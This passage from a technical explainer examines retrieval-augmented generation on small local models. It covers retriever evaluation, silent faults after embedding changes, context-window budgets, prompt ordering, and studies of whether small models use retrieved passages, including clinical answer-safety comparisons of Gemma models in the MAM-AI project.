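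On the Kenyan case descriptions that nurses wrote, EmbeddingGemma's precision was 0.396, about half its score on the generated questions. Gecko's was 0.270, so the newer model was still better, but by a much smaller margin.

The reranker that Ren tried did even worse at carrying its gains over to the nurses' questions. Ren trained two small rerankers on 158,993 graded pairs of questions and passages and used them to reorder Gecko's results. On the generated questions, precision rose from 0.485 to between 0.72 and 0.79. On the Kenyan questions it stayed between 0.24 and 0.28, about where it had been without a reranker, and Ren left the rerankers out of the final system. Anyone choosing a retriever should therefore test it on questions that real users have written, even if there are only 60 of them. (Better retrieval also failed to improve MAM-AI's answers on average, for reasons that lie mostly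 with the generator.)

### Two questions about the same patient

Ren's most instructive example is a pair of questions that differ only in the name of the complaint. Both describe a 20-year-old woman in the second trimester of her first pregnancy and ask for the recommended treatments. In one she has "severe nausea", and in the other "hyperemesis gravidarum", the medical term for severe, persistent vomiting in pregnancy. The retriever found three different passages for each.

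| | "Severe nausea" | "Hyperemesis gravidarum" |
|---|---|---|
| First passage | A management section from document A, with named drugs and a list of tests | A management section from document B, with fluids, vitamins and "an antiemetic" |
| Second passage | The reasons behind a guideline's recommendations | A student exercise |
| Third passage | The recommendations themselves, including reassurance and ginger | The definition of the condition from document A |
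| Drugs in the answer | Promethazine, prochlorperazine, metoclopramide, or a corticosteroid such as methylprednisolone | An unnamed antiemetic, and possibly prednisolone |
| Other care in the answer | Hospital care, urine and blood tests, an ultrasound scan, checks on the fetal heart rate | Hospital admission, fluids by drip, vitamins and iron, a gradual return to food |

An antiemetic is a drug for nausea and vomiting, so "an antiemetic will be given" does little more than restate the question. The management section, which names the drugs, was in the collection both times and contains the words "hyperemesis gravidarum", but the retriever ranked the definition from the same document above it. Keyword search might not have helped, because the definition and the student exercise also contain the term.

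Ren presents the first answer as specific and the second as vague, which is fair for the advice on drugs. But the first answer leaves out rehydration, which the second includes, because the passage on fluids came from document B. Each answer lacks the information missing from its passages. The second answer's only citation is also wrong, because it credits the advice on prednisolone to the second passage, the student exercise, when the advice came from the first passage.

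One pair of questions can't show how often wording makes this much difference, but a possible remedy is to search with several versions of the question and merge the results. Open WebUI does this when it searches external databases. It takes the top result for each version, then the second result for each, and so on, and removes duplicates. For the two nausea questions, this would put both management sections at the top of the merged list, so the generator would receive the information on both drugs and fluids.

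The generator can write the other versions of the question. In Cheng and Lai's system, it can clarify the question and extract keywords before the search. This takes extra time on a device that is already slow, so Ren suggests having the model write only a short, normalised query. A fixed list of synonyms, such as "cancel" and "terminate", adds almost no time and may be enough for an office.

### Faults that local software doesn't report

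A change of settings can break a working retriever without producing an error message. The most serious case is a change of embedding model. Embedding models represent text as lists of numbers, and the same position in the list means different things in different models, so a question embedded by the new model can't be meaningfully compared with passages embedded by the old one.

In the two-number example from earlier, the old model embedded the question about cancelling as (4, 3), clause 14 as (3, 4) and the memo about the alarm code as (−3, 4). Suppose a new model embeds the same question as (−4, 3), while the stored passages keep their old numbers.

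- Question and clause 14: (−4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 0
- Question and alarm memo: (−4 × −3 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 0.96

The alarm memo now gets the score that clause 14 had before. Nothing in the number 0.96 shows that anything has gone wrong.

Open WebUI therefore requires its users to re-index after changing the embedding model. Its documentation describes several ways for the fault to persist or to arise elsewhere:

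- Re-indexing covers only files in knowledge bases, the program's shared document collections. Files that someone attached to a single chat keep their old embeddings, and the only cure is to upload them again.
- As noted earlier, a success message doesn't rule out failures. The line to look for in the server log begins "Failed to process".
- An external database must use the same embedding model as Open WebUI. The program doesn't re-embed documents stored there.
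- Some embedding models expect a short prefix before each stored text and a different one before each question. After a change to the prefix for stored text, old entries keep the old one until someone re-indexes.
- The template for the prompt contains a placeholder that marks where the passages go. If someone deletes it while editing the template, the retrieved text has nowhere to go.

Changing the passage length is less serious, because old and new passages remain comparable as long as the embedding model is the same. Results may be uneven, though, if their lengths differ a lot.

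The simplest way to catch retrieval failures is to keep a list of about ten questions whose answers are in known passages, including one about a file attached to a chat. Running them after every update or change of settings takes a few minutes. If a passage that used to rank first is suddenly no longer retrieved, the embeddings are the first thing to check.

### A token budget for a small window

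Many local installations have a context window of 4,096 tokens, often because their owners never changed the default. Ollama sets the default by the amount of memory on the graphics card: about 4,000 tokens below 24 GiB, 32,000 from 24 to 48 GiB, and 256,000 above that. Most laptops and consumer graphics cards fall into the lowest group, even when the model could handle much longer text.

English text has about four characters per token. Cheng and Lai estimated 2.04 million tokens for the 8.14 million characters of their company filings. A passage of 1,000 characters therefore takes about 250 tokens, and its source record perhaps another 40. A budget for the office assistant might look like this:

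| Part of the window | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions | 400 |
| Question | 50 |
| Space reserved for the answer | 600 |
| Left for passages | 3,046 |
| Total | 4,096 |

A prompt limited to 4,096 tokens has room for ten passages of 290 tokens each. It has room for only four passages of 2,500 characters, since each takes about 665 tokens with its source record. The same limit led Cheng and Lai to use short passages and forced them to use seven instead of ten.

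Earlier parts of a conversation also take up space. After two exchanges of 650 tokens each, only 1,746 tokens remain, enough for six of the shorter passages, so the third question can have room for less evidence than the first. The figure of four characters per token is only an average. Drug names, part numbers and many languages other than English need more tokens for the same length of text, so it is safer to count with the model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

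A user can raise the limit in Ollama with one setting, and a status command shows the window in use. A larger window needs more memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every token. If the model and these results no longer fit on the graphics card, part of the work moves to the slower main processor. Storing the intermediate results at 8 bits instead of 16 halves their size, usually with no noticeable loss of quality. Storing them at 4 bits reduces their size to a quarter, but the loss may become noticeable in long contexts.

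### What gets lost when the prompt is too long

The effect of an over-long prompt depends on the program that runs the model. The one behind MAM-AI rejects the prompt. When Ren put 20 passages into the prompt, the prompts for 8 of the 18 types of test question exceeded 4,096 tokens and produced no answer, which made the failure obvious.

Other programs may shorten the prompt and carry on. Open WebUI warns that with Ollama's 4,096-token default, retrieved data "may not be used at all or only partially processed". Neither this warning nor Ollama's own pages on context length specify which part goes missing, so there is no documented rule to design around. The possibilities have quite different effects:

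- If the program cuts from the beginning, the standing instructions probably go first, including any rule about citing sources or declining to answer. The top-ranked passages may follow.
- If it cuts from the end, the question itself may be lost, since it usually comes last.
- If it cuts from the middle, some of the passages disappear while the instructions and the question survive. The answer will look normal, and the user will probably blame the search.

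To find out which part of an overlong prompt gets cut, a builder can put a different code word into the instructions and into each passage, make the prompt longer than the context window, and ask the model to list all the code words. The missing ones show roughly where the cut fell. The builder also needs to run the test with a prompt that fits, as a control, because a small model may overlook a code word that is there. Software updates can change the behaviour, so the test is worth repeating after an update.

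It is better not to depend on the program to cut the prompt. The system can count the tokens before sending the prompt and remove whole passages, lowest-ranked first, until the rest fits with room for the answer. If it doesn't reserve that room, a 4,000-token prompt will fit in a 4,096-token context window but leave only 96 tokens, or about 70 words, for the reply.

A larger window can also cause failures. Ren found that when MAM-AI's model ran on the graphics chip of an Android tablet, prompts longer than roughly 5,000 tokens produced an endless row of asterisks instead of an answer. The same prompt gave the same result every time, which ruled out random token selection as the cause. The graphics chip computed with 16-bit numbers, and the output failed because rounding errors grew too large in long prompts. The same prompt worked on the main processor, which used 32-bit numbers. Forcing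 the graphics chip to use 32 bits also fixed the problem but made queries with ten to fifteen passages 21% to 34% slower. MAM-AI's limit of 4,096 tokens is about 900 tokens below the point of failure. This was one model on one device, but it shows why builders should test the longest permitted prompt on the actual hardware.

### The order of the prompt

The passages should come before the question. Most language models compute each token's representation only from the text up to that point, so the model can use the passages when interpreting the question only if they come first.

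In *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored an average of 12.1 points higher across four sets of multiple-choice questions when the text with the evidence came before the question and the options. Another test, closer to document search, gave ten models prompts containing one passage with the answer and four without it, which BM25 had found because their wording resembled the question. Putting the passages before the question again improved scores, by a similar or larger margin. Open WebUI puts the retrieved text before the user's question by default.

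The order of the passages also matters. According to *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), earlier studies found that language models pay most attention to the beginning and end of a long input and tend to neglect the middle. This is less of a concern with three short passages, but with ten it makes sense to put the highest-ranked passage at the beginning or the end, and to test both positions with the model in use.

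### How many passages to include

Each passage added to the prompt raises the chance that the prompt contains the answer, but also the chance that it contains something misleading. Researchers use the term "hard negative" for a passage that ranks high but doesn't contain the answer, such as the notice clause from the window-cleaning contract.

*Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) found that distracting passages can lead a model to a wrong answer even when the correct passages come first in the prompt. Small models may be especially vulnerable, since *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) found that even capable ones struggle to base their answers on the retrieved text.

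More passages also take more time. On Ren's tablet, the main processor took about 13 seconds to produce the first word of an answer with no passages in the prompt and about 55 seconds with fifteen. The whole answer took around 43 seconds with three passages and more than a minute at some point beyond five. On the graphics chip, it took between 14 and 24 seconds with any number of passages up to fifteen. These times come from an expensive tablet and an earlier prompt that drew shorter answers, so nurses with cheaper devices would wait longer.

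The audit questions from the previous section can help the builder choose how many passages to include. For each of the 60 questions, the builder notes how far down the list the first complete answer appears. Suppose it is among the top three for 40 questions, the top five for 47 and the top ten for 48. Going from three passages to five gains seven questions, while going from five to ten gains only one more and adds five passages to every prompt, most of them useless. Five would be a sensible choice if the device is fast enough and the model's answers don't get worse.

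A system can also shorten the passages instead of reducing their number. In *From Retrieved Context to Runtime Control*, Feric, Taherin and colleagues (2026) used a small model to delete the less important words from retrieved Wikipedia passages before passing them to Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. When they kept 30% of the text, the answers scored about as well as with the full text, and the graphics chip used 30% to 53% less energy. When they kept only 15%, scores fell by 4 to 10 points. Keeping 90% used more energy than leaving the text alone, because the model that did the shortening also used energy.

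The test used only 100 questions per setting, so it would have missed small losses, and it scored answers by how many words they shared with a short reference answer. This is weak evidence that shortening passages is safe for a contract or a drug protocol, where deleting a single "not" or "unless" can reverse the meaning. A shortened passage also no longer matches the document word for word, which makes citations harder to check. For such documents, a few complete passages are safer than many shortened ones.

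## Whether small models use the passages they are given

A passage that contains the answer helps only if the model takes the answer from it. Estimates of how often small models do this vary widely. In the study with the lowest figure, a model with 7 billion parameters answered about 23% of questions correctly when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Other studies report figures from under 40% to 83% for models of similar size. Much of the difference probably comes from how each study chose its passages and marked the answers.

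### Five models, with and without a gold passage

The pessimistic result comes from Sanchit Pandey's *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, which tested five models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters. Half the 1,000 questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions people typed into Google. The other half came from HotpotQA, where a typical question needs facts from two Wikipedia articles. The passages came from a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia, cut into 500,000 pieces of 100 words.

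Each of the four smaller models answered the questions without passages, with passages found by an embedding search, and with a gold passage, meaning one that contains the reference answer. The sample held a gold passage for 756 of the questions, and the main results cover only those. The score was exact match, so an answer counted only if it was the same as the reference answer, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles such as "the".

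Pandey also split the questions separately for each model. A question that the model answered correctly without passages counted as known, and any other question as unknown. The split separates two effects of adding passages: they can supply an answer that the model lacked, and they can spoil one that it had. Without passages, every model scores 0% on its unknown questions and 100% on its known ones by definition. With passages, the scores were:

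| Model size | Share of questions known | Unknown, retrieved passages | Unknown, gold passage | Known, retrieved passages | Known, gold passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360M | 1.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5B | 9.0% | 4.6% | 10.0% | 36.0% | 43.0% |
| 3B | 13.6% | 6.2% | 12.8% | 46.4% | 54.4% |
| 7B | 18.5% | 8.0% | 14.6% | 48.8% | 58.4% |

The 360M model answered only 11 questions correctly without a passage, so its results for known questions mean little. Qwen2.5-7B missed 85% of the questions it couldn't answer alone, even when given the gold passage, which contains the answer. Adding that passage also led it to miss 42% of the questions it had answered correctly alone.

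A program then sorted the 2,588 wrong answers that the four models gave with a gold passage. For the 7B model, 61% of the wrong answers had no meaningful overlap with the passage, and another 24% were refusals. In one case, the 3B model was asked which country contains the Jutland Peninsula (Denmark) and replied that the peninsula was "a large body of water". Changing the instructions hardly helped. On a trial set of 200 questions, the 3B model scored 12.0% when told to answer from the context and 12.5% when told to use the context only if it helped, compared with 19.5% with no passages.

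The fifth model, Llama 3.1 8B, ran at 16-bit precision on 200 questions and was not tested with gold passages. It scored 24.0% without passages and 17.5% with passages from embedding search. The other models' 4-bit precision is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### The net effect of adding passages

Whether passages help overall depends on how many questions fall into each group:

net change = (share unknown × gain on unknown) − (share known × loss on known)

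On known questions, the 7B model loses 51.2 points with retrieved passages (from 100 to 48.8) and 41.6 points with a gold passage (from 100 to 58.4).

- Retrieved passages: 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 = −3.0 points
- Gold passage: 0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6 = 11.9 − 7.7 = +4.2 points

The model did slightly worse with passages from a real search than with no passages, and even a perfect search would have helped it little. The 1.5B and 3B models also lost between one and two points with retrieved passages.

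The formula also gives a break-even share of known questions, gain / (gain + loss), above which passages do more harm than good. For the 7B model, that share is 13.5% (8.0 / 59.2) with retrieved passages and 26% (14.6 / 56.2) with gold ones.

When the questions are about private documents, such as the office's cleaning contract, the model knows almost none of the answers beforehand. The second term of the formula then disappears, and passages can add right answers but not remove them. But because the formula counts only right answers, the net change is zero if passages lead the model to replace "I don't know" with a wrong notice period, even though the office is worse off.

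### Gold passages that may not answer the question

The weakest part of the study is how it chose gold passages. Pandey searched the sample for the text of the reference answer, so a passage could qualify by coincidence. For example, the reference answer to "When was the Eiffel Tower built?" is 1889, which a passage about an election in 1889 would also contain.

The paper acknowledges that some matches may be incidental, but its numbers suggest that many are. The sample holds about one Wikipedia article in fifty, so the best article for a given question has only about a 2% chance of being there. Yet 75.6% of the questions had a matching passage. Some facts appear in several articles, but hardly often enough to explain that share. Embedding search also placed a matching passage in its top 20 for only about 34% of the questions, which means that a good embedding model didn't rate most of the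 gold passages as likely answers either.

HotpotQA adds another problem. Its questions usually need two articles, and a single passage with the final answer may lack the fact that connects it to the question. (The 7B model nevertheless did slightly better on HotpotQA's unknown questions than on those from Natural Questions, 16.9% against 12.5%.)

The error categories also mean something different if the passage doesn't answer the question. Refusing is then correct, and an answer that doesn't overlap with the passage may be a reasonable attempt from memory. To check this, Pandey removed the 15% of gold passages with the lowest scores, and the results changed by at most a point. This is reassuring only if the unsuitable passages were few and had low scores.

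### Wordy answers and a split based on one run

Exact match also rejects some correct answers. One model replied that the Eiffel Tower "was constructed between 1887 and 1889" for the World's Fair, and got no credit because the reference answer was just "1889". Giving credit for such replies raises the 7B model's score on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%. This is still low, so wordiness explains only part of the result. Wordiness may also inflate the loss on known questions, because a question counts as known only if the model's answer matched the reference exactly when it had no passage.

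Splitting questions into known and unknown by whether the model answered them correctly without passages exaggerates both the gains and the losses, because the known group starts at 100% and can only fall, while the unknown group starts at 0% and can only rise. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly on any run, and passages make no difference. On the first run, without passages, it gets about 20 right, and these become the known questions. On the second run, with passages, it gets about 4 of those 20 right and 16 of the other 80. The passages would seem to have destroyed 80% of the known answers and supplied 20% of the unknown ones.

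Real models are more consistent than this. With fixed settings, the same prompt gives the same answer, but adding any text to the prompt can change the answer when the choice was close. This doesn't affect the net effect, because the false gains and losses cancel out (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 80 = 0), so the figures of −3.0 and +4.2 points are more trustworthy than the larger ones for each group.

A smaller comparison, which also avoids the split, covers the 70 of 200 trial questions whose retrieved passages contained the reference answer. The 3B model got 26 of these right without the passages and 19 with them. The sample is small, and wordy answers could account for some of the difference, but the passages didn't help. Llama 3.1 8B also scored lower with retrieved passages (25.3) than without them (34.5) on F1, which here gives partial credit for shared words.

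A mistake in the reported search results makes the retriever look worse than it was. According to the main text, embedding search put a passage with the answer in its top five for 16.3% of the 1,000 questions. The appendix gives 28.2% for Natural Questions, 20.8% for HotpotQA and 0% for a third collection, PopQA, which was not part of the main test. The average of all three is 16.3%, but the average without PopQA is 24.5%. Leaving out PopQA also raises the figure for BM25 from 10.5% to 15.7%, and the figure for the two methods combined from 14.9% to 22.4%.

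This doesn't affect the gold-passage results. But even by the corrected figure, about three quarters of the questions came with no useful passage, so the 3-point loss reflects the poor collection as much as the model's poor reading. An office folder or a set of clinical guidelines normally covers far more of its users' questions.

### The same model with annotated passages

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) also tested Qwen2.5-7B at 4-bit precision, along with Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B, on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The benchmark mainly tests false passages, but in one condition that supplies only good passages, the models scored 53.3% to 72.8% exact match, depending on the model and question set.

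These figures somewhat overstate how well the models do. They cover only the 532 questions whose answers Setiawan could replace with convincing false ones for another part of the test, and such questions tend to have short, clear answers. With good passages, the models scored higher on these questions than on the rest, by 22.6 points in Natural Questions and 10.7 points in HotpotQA. Over all 1,000 questions, the models answered 91.7%, and 56.9% of those answers matched exactly, so they got roughly 52% of all questions right. The comparable figure for Pandey's 7B model, with known and unknown questions combined, is about 23%.

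Memory alone doesn't explain the models' accuracy with passages. Without passages, they answered only 12.0% of the 532 easier questions correctly, more than 40 points lower. The 12.0% somewhat understates what they knew, since the instructions let them decline and Phi-4-mini declined 95% of the HotpotQA questions, but the gap is large enough that the passages could still have helped considerably.

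Several differences in design could explain why the two studies disagree:

| | Pandey | Setiawan |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as gold | Any passage containing the text of the answer | The passages that the question sets themselves list as evidence |
| Evidence for a HotpotQA question | One matching passage | Both supporting passages |
| Amount of evidence | One gold passage, placed first | Five places, filled by repeating the gold passages |
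| Form of the answer | Free text | A fixed form with separate fields for the answer and the reasoning |

The choice of passages probably matters most, because a model can't extract an answer that a passage doesn't give. The fixed form also matters because it lets the model put its explanation in one field and a bare "1889" in another, where exact match can count it as correct. Repeating the same passage up to five times, which no real retriever would do, may also make the answer harder to miss.

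Irrelevant text made little difference in this setup. When Setiawan replaced two of the five passages with hard negatives, exact match among the answered questions fell only from 56.9% to 54.9%. This is hard to reconcile with Pandey's suggestion that the mere presence of passages makes answers worse.

Neither study varies these features one at a time, so the results don't show how much each contributes. Running Pandey's prompts and scoring on Setiawan's passages would show how much depends on the passages alone. For now, Pandey's results are good evidence that a small model in a simple setup can do worse with poor passages than with none, but weak evidence that it can't find an answer in a passage that contains it.

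### Where other studies find a gain

Misrahi, Chirkova and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation*, tested two ordinary Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, on a wide range of questions and documents. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct, so a long answer could count. With gold passages for Natural Questions, the 1B model scored 73% and the 8B model 83%. With retrieved passages, both improved on most of the question sets, but got worse on the last two in this table:

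| Questions about | 1B alone | 1B with passages | 8B alone | 8B with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical research | 48% | 68% | 64% | 76% |
| Film plots | 18% | 47% | 32% | 63% |
| Trivia, using web search results | 38% | 57% | 55% | 75% |
| IBM technical support | 52% | 54% | 49% | 59% |
| Personal finance | 54% | 50% | 55% | 51% |
| University course syllabuses | 37% | 30% | 40% | 26% |

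The judge was probably too generous. A 1B model with no documents is very unlikely to know the answers to half of IBM's support questions, which Misrahi and colleagues describe as unanswerable without the right document. The scores of 73% and 83% may therefore be too high, while 14.6% is probably too low. The comparison between a model alone and the same model with passages should be more reliable, since the same judge scored both.

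The film plots are the closest match to a private folder, because the questions concern details that a model is unlikely to remember. Passages more than doubled the 1B model's score there. Course syllabuses look even more like office documents, yet passages made both models worse. This may be partly because some of the questions have "the syllabus doesn't say" as their reference answer. A model with no syllabus will often reply that it lacks the information, which counts as correct for those questions. Misrahi and colleagues also point out that a question about how one course is graded can bring up another course's grading rules. Similarly, a question about the cleaning contract can bring up the window-cleaning contract.

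Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) report results closer to Pandey's in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*. They tested five models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten sets of medical questions, using four retrieval methods and four document collections. On questions with free-text answers, the best collection raised each model's average score by at most 1.2 points out of 100 on a measure of shared wording. On multiple-choice questions, passages made the small models worse. Mistral 7B's score, for example, fell from 75.7% to between 68.6% and 72.3%, depending on the collection.

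These models already knew most of the answers, though. Llama 3.1 8B got 82.8% of the multiple-choice questions right without help, so passages could correct at most 17.2% of its answers and could make it get some of the others wrong. The share of known questions is far above any plausible break-even point in the net-effect formula.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also selected 100 questions about medical research for which a language model judged that every retriever had found enough information. On these questions, the results depended more on model family than on size. With passages from BM25, the score for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 41% to 58%, and the score for the 70B version rose from 41% to 66%. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 41% to 38%, and the 72B version's fell from 38% to 35%. Each three-point drop could be chance, but neither Qwen model gained anything from passages that supposedly held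 the answer, so the problem can't be limited to small models.

Adding 20 unrelated documents reduced performance far more than Setiawan's two hard negatives did. Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 58% to 30%, well below its score without passages. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) likewise found that long, noisy passages hurt small models, more so than large ones. It also found that small models could approach larger systems on questions about research papers when the retrieval suited the task.

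Retrieval seems to help most when the model lacks a specific fact. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), which used 250 questions about fusion research, retrieved literature raised the score of a Gemma 4 model from 34.7 to 48.5, while GPT-5.4, a much larger commercial model, went only from 63.2 to 63.9. (Gemma 4 comes in sizes from about 2 to 33 billion parameters, so the model may have been too large for a phone.)

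*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) found that retrieval helped on Natural Questions mostly when it supplied a single concrete detail, such as a year, a number or a name. It didn't help with school arithmetic problems, for which the search returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings. Most questions to an office assistant call for a single concrete detail.

### Better retrieval without better answers in MAM-AI

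MAM-AI offers a test closer to real use, because its 312 Kenyan case descriptions came from nurses and its passages came from an actual search. Ren used a language model to score the answers by key-fact recall, the share of facts on an expert's list that an answer includes, with half credit for partial mentions.

Replacing the Gecko embedding model with EmbeddingGemma had raised the share of useful passages on these questions from 27% to 40%. The answers didn't improve, and the system did best with no retrieval:

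| Retrieval | Key-fact recall, original prompt | Key-fact recall, final prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 32.8% |
| Gecko | 12.5% | 26.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 12.6% | 27.9% |

The final prompt requires first-line treatment before any advice to refer the patient. With the original prompt, the generator told the nurse to see a doctor in about a third of its answers, which could have hidden a benefit from better passages. The final prompt cut such answers to 3%, but the order of the three setups stayed the same. Chance is also unlikely to explain the lead of the version without retrieval. When Ren repeated one of the setups, its score changed by 1.3 points, while the gap between EmbeddingGemma and no retrieval was 5 points.

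Ren counts the two rerankers' failure as separate evidence for the same conclusion, because key-fact recall stayed at about 12% with them. But the rerankers hadn't improved the passages for the Kenyan questions, so there was no reason to expect better answers. Only the change of embedding model tests whether better passages lead to better answers.

These results also don't show that the generator ignores its passages. In the two nausea cases, it followed them closely and omitted only details that they lacked. An answer based on three passages, most of them short on detail, can easily contain fewer of the expert's facts than one that draws freely on the model's training. The problem in MAM-AI is more likely that the model sticks to passages with too little information than that it reads too little of the passage, which is the supposed problem in Pandey's study.

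### Why the cost grows with the size of the model

Ren also compared generators of different sizes, first without retrieval. Key-fact recall rose from 27% with a 2B model to about 47% with models of around 30 billion parameters, then levelled off. The share of potentially harmful or dangerous answers fell from 26% with the 2B model to 16% with the 4B model in MAM-AI, and to between 6% and 9% with models of 26 to 33 billion parameters. Numerical precision made little difference, with the 4B model scoring 32.8% at 4 bits and 32.0% at 16 bits.

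Adding passages lowered larger models' scores more in Ren's tests on HealthBench, a set of health questions with marking criteria written by physicians. An answer gains credit for each criterion it meets and loses some for each thing it should have avoided. Retrieval lowered the score by 0.01 for the 4B model and by 0.10 for a 33B model, while the best models scored about 0.27 without retrieval. *M4-RAG* (2025) found a similar trend in models that handle both images and text. Retrieval initially helped the smaller models, but the larger ones eventually did as well or better without it.

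The net-effect formula suggests that this happens because larger models can answer more questions without passages, so they have more correct answers to lose when passages are added. In Pandey's results, the loss on these questions falls from 64 points at 1.5B parameters to 51 at 7B, but their share of all questions doubles, so the total loss rises from 5.8 points to 9.5.

Ren argues that a model which can already answer the question is the wrong test of whether a passage helps, because it has little to gain and can still be distracted. The larger models' results therefore don't show that the passages are worthless. For the small model, Ren suggests three reasons why passages might lower the score: it makes poor use of good passages, three passages may contain only a fragment of a longer procedure, and the guidelines don't cover some of the questions well. The experiments don't show how much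 each contributes. Ren leans towards the first, and proposes training the generator to use its passages better and then repeating the comparison with live retrieval.

### The case for keeping retrieval anyway

Despite the lower scores, Ren kept retrieval in MAM-AI for three reasons. It gives nurses a cited passage to check, which an answer from the model's memory lacks. A model that works from a source is less likely to invent something. The guidelines may also contain a local protocol or dose that the model never learned.

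The strongest of these arguments is that the nurse can check an answer, provided the citation points to the right passage and the nurse has time to read it. The claim about invention has less support from Ren's own comparison, in which about 16% of the answers were potentially harmful or dangerous whether or not the model had passages. The argument from local knowledge is plausible, but the Kenyan questions were a poor test of it because they weren't written to draw on Zanzibar's protocols.

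Retrieval is easier to justify for an office assistant, because the model can't answer questions about the office's cleaning contract from memory. The important measures are how often the model reads the relevant clause correctly and whether it declines to answer when the clause is missing.

### Measuring the effect on local questions

The published figures range too widely to predict how a particular system will do. A builder can get a more useful estimate from the 60 audit questions by running each one four times:

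1. without passages;
2. without passages again, but with the instructions slightly reworded;
3. with the passages that the system retrieves;
4. with one or two complete passages that a person has picked by hand.

A person should mark the 240 answers as right, wrong or declined, ignoring wordiness. The hand-picked passages must answer the question, not just contain the right number or name. Comparing the first run with the second shows how many answers change for no good reason. A gain or loss from passages is meaningful only if it is clearly larger than that number.

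Suppose the model gets 4 questions right without passages, 36 with retrieved passages and 51 with hand-picked ones. It can clearly use the documents, and most of the remaining errors come from the search. If it gets only 25 right with hand-picked passages, a better retriever won't be enough. Shorter prompts with less irrelevant text are worth trying first, because they cost nothing. For instance, Phi-3.5-mini failed to find the landlord's house rules when Fan and colleagues gave it ten passages, a list of 50 names and topics, and a list of 50 relationships between them.

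For a few facts that people ask about often and that must be right, the system can skip the reading step. *Noēsis* (2026) describes a design that works out such answers in advance and has the model repeat the stored value word for word. With this help, a 2B model was as accurate on facts as larger ones. An office could do the same with a table of its contracts, notice periods and renewal dates. Someone would have to fill in the table and keep it up to date, and it would answer only the questions its columns cover.

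## Choosing or training a model to stay within its sources

If a small model answers the audit questions badly, a builder can replace it with another model or train it to use its passages better. Replacing it is much cheaper, and models of the same size can differ a lot in how often they contradict their passages or add claims that aren't in them. The usual benchmark scores don't show this difference, and can even be higher for the worse model.

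### Two Gemma models of the same size

Before choosing Gemma 4 E4B for MAM-AI, Ren compared it with the older Gemma 3n E4B. Both models answered the 312 Kenyan case descriptions from retrieved passages under three prompts: the original, the final one with its rules against deflection (telling the nurse to see a doctor instead of giving advice), and a longer one that added the steps of a consultation.

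| Model and prompt | Key-fact recall | Deflections | Potentially harmful | Flagged as dangerous | Unfaithful with gold passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, original | 13.9% | 32.7% | 12.8% | 0 | 2.6% |
| Gemma 4, final | 27.9% | 3.2% | 15.7% | 1 | 3.3% |
| Gemma 4, longer | 33.8% | 1.6% | 17.0% | 0 | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3n, original | 29.7% | 1.9% | 24.4% | 4 | 6.3% |
| Gemma 3n, final | 35.1% | 0.6% | 31.4% | 11 | 6.5% |
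| Gemma 3n, longer | 38.9% | 0.0% | 28.8% | 15 | 6.7% |

The last column comes from a separate test, in which the models received gold passages for 2,989 questions. An answer counted as unfaithful if it contradicted those passages or made a clinical claim they didn't support. AI models also judged faithfulness and probably missed some cases, so the comparison is more reliable than the rates.

Under every prompt, Gemma 3n conveyed more of the key facts but gave far more answers that could hurt a patient. One recommended the antibiotic ceftriaxone for a jaundiced two-week-old, although the drug can cause brain damage in such infants. Another gave about a tenth of the correct penicillin dose for syphilis.

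No clinician has confirmed any of these errors. One AI model flagged answers as dangerous, and a second, Claude Opus 4.8, re-examined them. It upheld all four of Gemma 3n's flags under the original prompt, about 10 of 11 under the final prompt, and about 7 of 15 under the longer one. It judged Gemma 4's only flag a false alarm. The apparent rise in dangerous answers from 11 to 15 under the longer prompt may therefore not be real, but the gap between Gemma 3n and Gemma 4 remains. Ren did not have the unflagged answers re-examined, so either Gemma model may have given other dangerous ones.

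The table suggests that Gemma 4 is the better choice even for someone who wants both helpfulness and safety, though Ren presents the choice as one between a helpful model and a safe one. With the longer prompt, Gemma 4 conveyed more key facts than Gemma 3n did with the original prompt (33.8% against 29.7%) and gave fewer potentially harmful answers (17.0% against 24.4%). Comparing the models under the same prompt hides this advantage, because Gemma 4 needs stronger prompting to give advice.

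Someone who looked only at HealthBench scores would have chosen Gemma 3n. It scored between 0.08 and 0.12, depending on the prompt, while Gemma 4 scored between 0 and 0.05. HealthBench's deductions were nearly the same for both models, so the total mostly reflected how much each answer covered.

Faithfulness also depends less on model size than one might expect. Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion parameters, was unfaithful in 2.5% of answers with the original prompt and 3.7% with the final one, about the same as Gemma 4. It did clearly better than Gemma 4 only with the longer prompt, at 1.0%.

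### What the rules against deflection cost

The rules against deflection also allow Gemma 4 to name standard drugs and doses. With these rules, deflections fell from 102 of the 312 answers to 10, but potentially harmful answers rose from 40 to 49.

The advice itself may not have become riskier. If none of the deflections counted as potentially harmful, 40 of the 210 answers that gave advice under the original prompt were potentially harmful (19%), compared with 49 of 302 under the final prompt (16%). Gemma 4 looked safer with the original prompt partly because it gave less advice.

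In the test with gold passages, the new prompt roughly doubled the number of answers with unsupported additions, from 28 to 55 of 2,989. Contradictions fell from 51 to 44, so unfaithful answers rose from 79 to 99 overall. Among the answers flagged for checking, refusals fell from 27 to 7. Ren concludes that the prompt turned refusals into unsupported additions. The totals fit this explanation, although they don't show what happened to individual answers.

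An unsupported addition can be correct, such as sound medical advice that is missing from the three passages. But the nurse can't check it against the passages, and a small model is more likely than a large one to get such details wrong.

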